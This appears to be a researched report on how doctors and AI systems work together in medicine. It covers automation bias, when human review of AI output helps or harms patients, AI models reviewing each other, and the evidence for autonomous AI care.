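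Radiology has a longer record of doctors and AI working together successfully. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which AI helped residents find hip fractures on X-rays, and one in which software for detecting bleeding inside the skull worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. In an experiment with MRI scans of brain tumours, radiologists became more accurate with AI support, and so did an AI with radiologists' support. The second arrangement benefited patients more.

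Some claims about radiology go further than their evidence. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (2026) argues that people and AI together can outperform either alone, and cites as one example a study of chest X-rays in which AI drafted the reports. Radiologists worked faster and detected more abnormalities without a loss of overall quality. These are advantages for a hospital that has to employ a radiologist anyway, but showing that the combination outperforms AI alone would also require knowing how the AI's drafts performed without a radiologist.

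### AI systems that review one another

If combining a doctor with an AI works because they make different mistakes, the AI's partner does not have to be human. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reported that single models included the right diagnosis among their top five in 59.0% of cases on average, compared with 69.1% for pairs of models and 75.3% for groups of three.

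Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements on the NOHARM cases: a model reviewed and revised its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or one model merged answers that several others had written independently. The better arrangements reduced potential harm, but only when a strong model produced the final answer. A weak final reviewer could make the result worse, as also happens when a person who is weaker than the AI makes the final decision. Reviewing another model's work improved scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review, presumably because models from different companies share fewer mistakes.

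Bokov and colleagues had AI "specialists" in different fields give separate opinions on 190 published cases and then agree on a joint report. An AI judge calibrated on physicians' ratings scored the joint reports higher than the main specialist's original opinion on all five criteria used for both, with some of the largest gains in factual grounding and setting priorities. The improvement may partly reflect the extra computation, since a single model also improves when given several attempts. Bokov and colleagues cite another study in which teams of AI agents were only moderately more accurate than single models despite using more than ten times as much text. They also warn that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority opinion.

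These results weaken but do not refute the argument that human reviewers are needed because only a person can bring a fresh perspective. Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more often than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so a physician's answer was more independent than another model's. But an additional model can review every case in seconds, and nobody has yet shown how much a doctor would add to a well-designed team of current models.

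### What a pair could achieve and what pairs do achieve

*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) distinguishes the best result a pair could achieve from the result it does achieve. A pair has the potential to do better than either member alone when one knows something the other does not, or is better at some part of the task. In trials with written cases, the doctor and the AI read the same text, so they mostly have the same information. A doctor in a clinic can also see that the patient is pale or sense that he is hiding something, so these trials may underestimate what she could add.

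Simple arithmetic explains why pairs so often fall short of their potential. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy, *p* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *q* the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. The accuracy of the pair is then

*A* + *p*(1 − *A*) − *qA*

The doctor improves on the AI only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. This requires *p*(1 − *A*) to be greater than *qA*, where *A* is the AI's accuracy, *p* is the share of its errors she corrects, and *q* is the share of its right answers she changes to wrong ones. In Zöller's study, physicians knew the answer in about 35% of the cases that a model missed. Suppose the doctor can correct that share of the AI's errors. If the AI is right in 60% of cases, she corrects 14 errors per 100 cases and improves the result as long as she spoils fewer than 23% of its right answers. If the AI is right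 in 95% of cases, she corrects fewer than two errors per 100 and makes the result worse if she spoils even 2% of its right answers.

So as AI improves, a doctor whose own ability hasn't changed can go from improving the AI's results to making them worse. This fits the reversal in the 2024 meta-analysis and is consistent with HealthBench, where physicians' edits improved the answers of OpenAI's 2024 models. However, the arithmetic treats all errors as equal. Preventing one death would outweigh many small mistakes, so a hospital would have to compare harm rather than the number of errors before deciding that a doctor's corrections were not worth having.

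Designers have often had the AI explain itself to raise *p* without raising *q*. The evidence that this works is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 update they were associated with larger gains over humans working alone. Among 53 medical studies that dealt with explanations or the AI's uncertainty, Strong and colleagues counted 38 in which explanations improved understanding or accuracy. They also counted 22 experiments in which the format mattered; some formats added to clinicians' mental load or made them rely on the AI too much.

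Dividing the task looks more promising than having both parties do all of it. In the 2026 update, pairs in which the human and the AI handled different parts did better relative to both humans alone and the stronger party. This is only a correlation, and the experiments differed in other ways. Strong and colleagues give an example from newborn care in which the AI did the searching and people made the judgement. Software compressed an hour-long recording of a baby's brain activity into about five seconds of sound, emphasizing the suspicious parts, and people who listened to it detected seizures about as accurately as experts who read the entire recording.

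Whether and when a doctor should see the AI's answer depends on how the two opinions are combined. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found greater benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they judged the case first. Everett's trial suggests the same for diagnosis and next steps. If the AI is stronger and the doctor has the final say, seeing its answer early makes her more likely to choose the better answer. But if an algorithm will combine the two opinions, she should not see the AI's answer at all, because the method depends on her mistakes being different from the AI's.

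Independent opinions also take a lot of time, since a doctor has to work through each case without the AI's help. Zöller and colleagues suggest reducing this work by having one doctor and a group of models diagnose every case, and asking a second doctor only if they disagree or the first doctor is unsure. This would save only the second doctor's time. It would also miss cases in which the doctor and the models confidently agree on a wrong diagnosis, though these were rare in their data.

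## Does human review become a formality as AI improves?

Once an AI is good enough, a doctor's review can make its answers worse. The point at which this happens depends on the share of the AI's errors she corrects and the share of its correct answers she overturns. Both shares may change as the AI improves.

### The error rate at which review stops helping

The arithmetic of the previous section also gives the error rate after review. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *s* (previously *p*) the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* (previously *q*) the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The errors that remain after review are those she missed plus those she introduced:

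final error rate = *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Human review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate, *e*, is greater than *f* ÷ (*s* + *f*), where *s* is the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects and *f* is the share of right ones she makes wrong. Suppose a doctor who reviews prescription renewals corrects half of the wrong ones (*s* = 0.5) and introduces errors into 2% of the right ones (*f* = 0.02). Her review reduces errors only if the AI gets more than 0.02 ÷ 0.52, or about 3.8%, of renewals wrong.

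| AI's error rate | Error rate after review | Cases reviewed per error corrected | Share of the doctor's changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 20 | 26% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 40 | 43% |
| 3.8% | 3.8% | 52 | 50% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 100 | 66% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 200 | 80% |

When the AI's error rate is 10%, a thousand renewals contain 100 errors. The doctor corrects 50 of them and introduces 18 new ones. When the rate is 2%, she corrects 10 and introduces about 20, although she is as skilled and careful as before.

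These figures treat all errors as equally harmful. If the errors she corrects are on average *w* times as harmful as those she introduces, review reduces harm when *e* is greater than *f* ÷ (*ws* + *f*). For example, *w* might be 10 if she mostly catches dangerous drug interactions and her own mistakes mostly delay a harmless renewal by a day. The break-even point then falls to about 0.4%, so review still reduces harm when the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases. In other tasks *w* may be below 1. For example, a doctor who wrongly dismisses a sepsis warning can do more harm than she prevents by cancelling several false alarms.

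In this model, every output is either right or wrong, correcting an error always produces a right answer, review takes no time or money, and *s* and *f* stay the same as the AI improves. The last assumption is probably the least realistic.

Human review can become a formality partly because checking takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which fully checking a draft takes 27 minutes and missing an error wastes 10 hours. Full checking then saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The paper tested this with an AI reviewer on drafts about companies' financial statements. In almost every review, the AI checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the break-even point. No people took part, but a doctor with a full waiting room has a similar incentive to stop checking once she believes errors are rare.

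### Review that changes nothing and review that does harm

Review is nominal when the doctor rarely changes the AI's output, whether it is right or wrong (*s* and *f* are both close to zero). The error rate barely changes, and patients wait a little longer. Review is harmful when she overturns so many correct outputs that she causes more harm than she prevents.

Review can also have no net effect on the number of errors even when the doctor regularly changes the AI's answers. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and the doctor corrects a quarter of its errors (*s* = 0.25) but wrongly changes 0.5% of its correct answers (*f* = 0.005). In a thousand cases, she corrects five errors and introduces about five. She may remember the errors she corrected and not know about the ones she introduced.

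Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing" for claims that a human in the loop makes a system safe, made without evidence that the human has any effect. They compare it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They draw on Ben Green's 2022 study of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that these policies assume without evidence that people can do this effectively, and that the policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms while avoiding accountability. European data law can also encourage organisations to add a reviewer in name only, because some of its protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and adding a reviewer may remove them.

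The critique is convincing where nobody has measured what the reviewers do. But Wilson and colleagues' test, whether the human has an evident effect, is too easy to pass because a harmful reviewer also has an effect. A better test would require estimates of *s* and *f*. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, takes this approach by treating human oversight as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing all need direct testing.

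### Why reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors

People tend to miss things they rarely encounter. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), data labellers missed a larger share of the items they were looking for when those items were rarer. When 10% of the items were targets, the average labeller missed 51.1% of the targets. A good clinical AI may be wrong in far fewer than 10% of cases, so its reviewers could miss an even larger share of its errors, although these experiments do not show how much larger.

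Asking several people to check the same output might not solve this. Pooling judgements usually reduces errors, but in one of the experiments it did not reduce misses when targets were rare, because more than half of the individual judgements about those targets were wrong. A second signature on a prescription may therefore add little if both doctors expect the software to be right.

The same people also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. This suggests that *f* may fall along with *s*, in which case review would become a formality rather than harmful. The outcome in a given hospital probably depends on the task and on what its doctors believe about the AI.

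Seeing the AI's answer can also reduce effort. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which members of the public judged whether statements were true. Participants who saw an AI's assessment spent less time and consulted fewer outside sources, with measures of effort 9% to 11% lower. This made only a small difference to their accuracy. The paper cites an earlier study in which more precise AI predictions reduced effort by nearly 40%.

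Doctors may also check less because they trust better models more. Xu, Wu and colleagues (*Do I Trust the AI?*, 2026) had 37 doctors evaluate analyses of clinical cases by different language models and by other doctors. The doctors rated models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but their ratings rose more slowly at higher scores. Doctors may therefore notice that AI has become good without noticing how much better the best models are. The study did not measure how carefully doctors checked the models' work.

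Reading a draft properly also takes time. In simulations described in *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would spend almost two hours editing.

Finally, the errors that remain as AI improves may be harder to recognize. Errors that doctors can easily spot, such as an impossible dose, are also easy for developers to remove. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) warn of "complementarity drift", in which a model becomes more accurate on average but its remaining errors increasingly fall on cases that clinicians also get wrong.

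In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, only the model is wrong in 60, only the clinician is wrong in 80, and both are wrong in 15. The model therefore makes 75 errors. If the clinician relies on her own knowledge, she can correct at most 60 of them, so *s* can be at most 80%. Suppose an update removes 50 of the errors that only the model made. The model then makes just 25 errors, but she can correct at most 10 of them, so *s* can be at most 40%. Her usefulness has fallen even though her skill, care and trust in the model have not changed.

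### How many errors do reviewers catch now?

Review clearly helps when drafts are poor. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. When drafts contain this many errors, a reviewer would have to introduce errors into many correct notes to do more harm than good.

The results are worse for fluent text with occasional errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages missed, on average, about two-thirds of the drafts with planted errors, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, about a quarter to a third of each, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes, although *For the record* suggests that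 omissions are especially hard to notice. On this evidence, the model's *s* of 0.5 is optimistic for AI-written messages.

### Experiments on automation bias

A reviewer may miss an error simply because she does not know the right answer. To detect automation bias, researchers therefore need to know how she would have done without the AI's advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures may not carry over to a real product, since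 the AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved decisions, while incorrect support made the professionals less accurate than they had been without AI. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

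Training in the use of AI does not reliably prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Half received unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations for six written cases, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Physicians could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

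Physicians who had access to the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning versus 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice in three cases rather than from being misled by bad advice.

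Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. They could hardly tell the two groups of notes apart, and found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale. It does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, and the comparison would not detect copying if the physician would have written the same thing anyway.

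### Citations can make wrong answers convincing

Many clinical AI tools show their sources so that doctors can check the answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this kind of checking with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before it answers. After seeing CORA's answer, the physician judged whether each cited passage supported it, then kept or changed her answer. The invitations did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

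Physicians corrected 110 of 736 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved and one got worse.

Citations made physicians more willing to accept both right and wrong advice:

| Situation | What the physician should do | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopt CORA's answer | 34.0% did | 76.9% did |
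| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep her own answer | 92.0% did | 34.8% did |

When CORA was wrong but a source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. They suggest that systems should show whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same topic, flag weak search results, and require an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer.

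The finding about wrong advice is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not vary the quality of the citations, and physicians rated it after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who found the answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously, so citation quality may not have caused all of the difference.

The study's counts also allow estimates of *s* and *f*. They imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, which is better than the physicians did with its help. When CORA was wrong, physicians still reached the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions, so *s* was about 0.34. When it was right, they reached a wrong answer in 67 of 644, so *f* was about 0.10. With these values, giving physicians the final say would reduce errors only if CORA were wrong more than about 24% of the time. It was wrong 12.5% of the time, even though it used Llama-4 Scout, which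 was far from the strongest model available.

### Algorithm aversion

Physicians worsened CORA's results mostly by rejecting good advice. In 61 of the 67 decisions where CORA was right and the physician's final answer was wrong, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's. Physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one only 17 times.

They rejected good advice in about 36% of the decisions where they could make that mistake, and accepted bad advice in about 35%. But CORA was usually right, so they had 171 chances to reject a correct answer they needed and only 48 to abandon a correct answer of their own. This imbalance grows as AI improves. Automation bias may be more alarming in an individual case, but algorithm aversion can lose more correct answers overall.

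Radiologists also tend to give AI predictions too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, with or without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough, which the researchers call "automation neglect".

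The radiologists also made the subtler mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement. Suppose a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the AI predicts pneumonia because of the same shadow. She should become only slightly more confident, but the radiologists reacted as though they had received separate evidence. As a result, the AI's very confident predictions helped, but its uncertain ones did harm.

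The patient's history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate. This supports the view that doctors can contribute something the AI lacks. But the radiologists did not combine the history well with the AI's prediction.

The fact-checkers in the online experiment gave the AI's assessments about the right weight, but rejected good advice because they were overconfident in their own judgement. If doctors are similar, showing them how accurate the AI is may not help much. They would need feedback on how often they themselves are wrong, which many doctors rarely get.

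### Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer

Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement of every case before they see the model's. This should raise *s*, because a doctor who already has an answer will notice when the model's answer differs from hers. It may also raise *f* if she becomes attached to her answer.

The evidence for having clinicians answer before they see the AI's opinion is mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's opinion first, and they did worse on final diagnoses and next steps. They also took about a minute longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. CORA's users all answered first, and many still abandoned right answers or kept wrong ones.

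A clinician's first judgement may be more useful if someone else settles any disagreement with the model. Amoei and colleagues propose sending these cases to an independent second clinician. In their example, the first clinician and the model disagree in 140 of 1,000 cases, setting aside cases where both are wrong in different ways. Accepting the model's answer every time would leave 75 errors. The second clinician would do better if she resolved more than about 57% of the disagreements correctly. This seems achievable, but these are the hardest cases, and nobody has tested the arrangement in a hospital.

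### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A hospital can also let the AI handle the cases in which it is confident and have people review the rest. Reviewers then get cases that contain more errors, and they can't override correct outputs in the cases the AI handles alone, though they are no better at catching errors.

Suppose the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and 12 of them are among the 100 cases it is least certain about. A doctor with an *s* of 0.5 and an *f* of 0.02 reviews only those 100. She corrects six errors and introduces about two, so the final error rate is about 1.6%. If she reviewed all 1,000 cases, it would be 3.0%. She also reviews about 17 cases for each error she corrects, instead of 100. Because errors are more common among these cases, she may stay more alert, but they may also be harder for her.

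Agarwal and colleagues used their data on radiologists to calculate the best way to divide the work. They found that for most patients, either the radiologist or the AI should decide alone, and that only rarely should a radiologist decide with the AI's help. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has proposed that AI read the cases in which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure.

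The fact-checking experiment tested a similar division. When people decided every case and saw the AI's assessment, they were right 72.3% of the time. The AI alone would have been right in about 73.3% of cases. When the AI decided the cases in which it was confident and people decided the rest, accuracy rose to 74.9%. Showing people the AI's assessment in the cases they decided made no significant difference.

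The benefit of dividing work between people and AI may not last. This experiment used GPT-4o. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. But the participants had no special training in fact-checking, so doctors might add more in medicine, especially if they know things about the patient that the AI does not.

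The method also depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors. In the 1,000-case example, eight errors reach patients unreviewed because the AI was confident in those answers. Amoei and colleagues therefore want other signs to trigger review as well, such as a rare disease, an unsupported citation, or inconsistent answers when the model is asked the same question twice.

### Warnings about individual answers

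Another approach is to tell doctors which answers deserve more scrutiny. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had received AI training. All had access to ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with serious errors planted in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average of three other developers' models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

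This is some of the best evidence that design changes can help reviewers. The warnings probably raised *s*, but the overall score does not show whether physicians also rejected more good advice. It is also unclear how much the physicians contributed, because the other models had already flagged suspicious answers, as in the NOHARM study's tests of AI reviewing AI. Half of the cases contained errors, so a red light was very likely to be justified. If only 2% of answers were wrong, even a fairly accurate warning system would produce many false alarms, which could raise *f* or lead doctors to ignore the warnings.

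### Sampled audits and checks on overrides

If the AI acts on most cases without approval, people can still audit a random sample. An audit can reveal a recurring error that the hospital can then fix for everyone, though it does not protect patients whose cases nobody audits. Reviewers can also spend more time on each case because they look at far fewer.

Audits need to be large when errors are rare. A perfect auditor would need to check about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of an error that occurs in 1% of cases. An auditor who recognizes only half of such errors would need to check about 600. A hospital could estimate what share of errors its auditors catch by planting known errors in the sample.

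Sample size is also a problem for the audit that Amoei and colleagues recommend before a hospital adopts a model. The audit compares the errors of clinicians working alone with those of the model on the same cases. In their example, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice as often as expected if their errors were independent. They suggest rejecting a model if this ratio is above 1.2. But even if the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of establishing that the ratio is no higher than 1.2, and an audit of 20,000 cases only a 60% chance. Few hospitals could audit that many cases alone, especially if they had to repeat the audit after every major update.

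Hospitals that keep a human in the loop should check whether overrides are right, because the override rate alone reveals little. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) reports that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. This is usually seen as a failure of the alerts, but the paper argues that each override is a valuable example of expert preference and that developers should train AI on it. That would work well if most overrides were right. In the model at the start of this section, however, two-thirds of the doctor's changes are wrong when the AI's error rate is 2%, and training on them would make the AI worse.

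A hospital could estimate *s* and *f* by having specialists judge a sample of overrides and approvals without knowing which answer came from the AI, or by comparing these decisions with later test results. Doctors who overturned too many correct outputs would then learn that they had. Measuring the two values doesn't change them unless the hospital acts on the results.

Reviewing AI agents that carry out several steps also requires checking what happens after a correction. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) proposes recording whether the original error persists after someone intervenes and whether a new problem appears. A doctor who tells an agent to cancel a drug has not solved the problem if the agent then orders another drug from the same family.

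### Lessons from aviation

Pilots have supervised reliable machines for decades. Ong and colleagues explain that automation made flying safer but also eroded pilots' skills and attention, which created a need for more automation. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle to control the plane's speed without realizing they had set it up wrongly. The plane became too slow to keep flying and crashed in San Francisco.

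Aviation's remedies give people something to do besides watching. Pilots check their altitude and remaining fuel against the flight plan at regular intervals. A doctor supervising a system that adjusts medication could similarly write down the blood pressure she expects before seeing the latest reading. This should increase *s*, because she would notice a discrepancy even if the software raised no alarm.

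Pilots also practise for failures they may never encounter in service. The European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Ong and colleagues recommend simulations for clinicians in which the AI fails, along with unannounced breaks from AI and monitoring of how often clinicians agree with it. Reviewers tend to miss errors they rarely see, so exposing them to more errors in simulations might help. If every simulation contains an error, however, clinicians may become too suspicious, so some simulations should reward them for accepting correct advice. These proposals come from experience in aviation, and Ong and colleagues report no trials of them with clinical AI.

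The comparison with aviation is limited because patients vary more than aircraft do, and older flight automation came with defined failure modes and standard alerts. For example, pilots may not use an automatic landing system in crosswinds above a certified maximum. A language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and it is not yet clear whether developers can make it detect when it has reached its limits as reliably as older flight automation does.

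Hospitals can still set external limits. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an AI's actions when the conditions that support them no longer hold. One such condition could be that reviewers have enough time. If a hospital finds that its doctors need two minutes to judge a prepared order properly, the software could stop releasing orders when a doctor approves them faster than that. The hospital would then have to provide more reviewers, review fewer cases, or admit that it is running an autonomous system.

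## Would patients do better with AI alone?

The best-known case for letting autonomous systems treat patients is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), a *JAMA* essay published in August. Its lead author is Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser. He wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow; Neal Khosla, who runs the virtual clinic company Curai Health; and Vinod Khosla, who has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

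The Khoslas stand to gain if autonomous care spreads. In a reply to the essay, the oncologist Vinay Prasad points out that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and says he would welcome an independent rebuttal to each. These interests are a good reason to scrutinise the evidence, but they do not make the argument wrong.

### The argument for autonomous care

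The essay is about the "cognitive" work of medicine. Its argument has four steps.

1. Generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Its lead will probably grow, because AI is improving rapidly while physicians who use it may lose skill.
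3. Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, so a person who corrects its errors is likely to make care worse.
4. AI alone may therefore soon give the best care at these tasks, and it will probably be ready for some workflows, "maybe many", by 2030.

The second step does not depend on the claim about deskilling, for which the evidence is mixed. AI's lead could grow even if physicians kept all their skills.

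For the third step, Emanuel and his co-authors cite the reviews of 106 experiments and 52 clinical studies, which support it as a tendency. But they apply it to humans "in (or on) the loop", which goes beyond the evidence, because in nearly all the systems in the larger review a person made the final decision in each case. A doctor who audits a sample of cases afterwards has far fewer chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The argument is therefore much stronger against compulsory approval than against monitoring.

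Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists other caveats. Physicians matched or outperformed AI in a few studies since 2024, for example in cases with atypical features. Models also remain unpredictable in some tests designed to cause errors, and robots cannot yet perform surgery or deliver babies by themselves. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay also exempts radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

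The essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. As epocrates notes, the models in the favourable studies are also out of date. That matters less, because if an old model outperformed physicians, its successors probably would too. An old model's failure is weak evidence about its successors, so it is reasonable to dismiss the old failures, but doing so does not show that newer models would succeed.

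### AMIE in simulated consultations

Much of the evidence for the first step comes from AMIE, Google's system for diagnostic conversations. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors playing patients consulted both AMIE and a primary care physician by text chat, in random order. The published version, by Tu and colleagues, covered 159 scenarios. Physicians who assessed the conversations rated AMIE's history-taking favourably in 85% of cases and the primary care physicians' in 50%.

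Two later studies, by Saab and colleagues and by Liévin and colleagues, added medical images and repeat visits. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists the main results of all three studies.

| Study | Task | Physicians | AI model | Physicians' result | AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnosis by text chat | 20 | PaLM 2, specially trained | 76% | 90% |
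| Saab and colleagues, 2026 | Diagnosis with skin photographs, heart tracings and documents | 19 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin and colleagues, 2026 | Treatment over several visits | 21 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, specially trained | 72% | 95% |

The first two rows show how often the right diagnosis was among the first three suggestions. The third shows how often assessors judged the plan for the first visit appropriate overall.

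All three studies compared AI working alone with physicians working alone. The physicians had to use text chat, which was unfamiliar to them, and could not examine patients or hear their voices. This probably made AI's lead larger than it would be in a clinic.

The scoring may also have favoured AI. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol gives an example from Liévin's study in which a physician wrote only that the patient should have an antibiotic. AMIE specified the drug, dose and duration, and added a check for penicillin allergy. AMIE's written plan is better, but the physician would have had to settle the same details before a pharmacy could dispense the drug. Topol also doubts that following guidelines more closely is always better, since many guidelines record expert opinion and none can allow for every patient's needs and fears.

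These models all have successors. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that the specialized design of Google's AMIE greatly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash, but when researchers moved it to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found that the model did almost as well without it. This supports the essay's forecast, because it suggests that general progress in AI can carry over to medicine without much specialized engineering.

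Physicians trailed AI more clearly in other studies the essay cites. On 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost per case, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Both results show that AI is very good at diagnosing difficult cases, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary practice, where doctors can look things up and most cases are more straightforward.

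### Emergency cases from hospital records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models partly on the written cases from the two GPT-4 trials by Goh and colleagues. On the five management cases, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, more than twice GPT-4's. But on the six diagnostic cases, it scored 97%, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or even the unaided physicians. The older scores came from the original trials, so differences between graders may explain part of the gap.

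The same researchers also used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The full o1 model and two experienced physicians read the information available at three points in each patient's stay and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell whether a person or a model had written them. The table shows how often the model's and each physician's lists contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

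| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

On arrival, when the least information was available, o1 succeeded with 51 patients and the better physician with 42. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objects to a press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency decisions. The model and the two physicians were giving second opinions on written records and made no decisions about these patients. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions often concern how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next. For example,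 a doctor can rightly order an urgent scan before knowing what is wrong.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, MIRA, that takes such steps in a simulation. MIRA uses GPT-4o and o1-preview and works inside a test version of an electronic health record, where it can order tests, prescribe medicines, schedule operations and admit patients. A second AI plays the patient and answers questions using a real patient's documented history.

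In 311 cases, MIRA made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions. In a separate test with 80 cases of pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, it admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed. It also admitted nine of the 42 who could have gone home. That is safer than sending home patients who need a bed, but it would fill beds in a busy hospital.

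The cases covered only eight diagnoses, and the physicians may have been less thorough than they would be at work. They ordered 28% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, while MIRA ordered 51%. The study also counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the hospital's discharge record. It therefore shows that MIRA agreed with the hospital's doctors more often than the physicians in the simulation did, but not that MIRA would have done better than the doctors who treated these patients.

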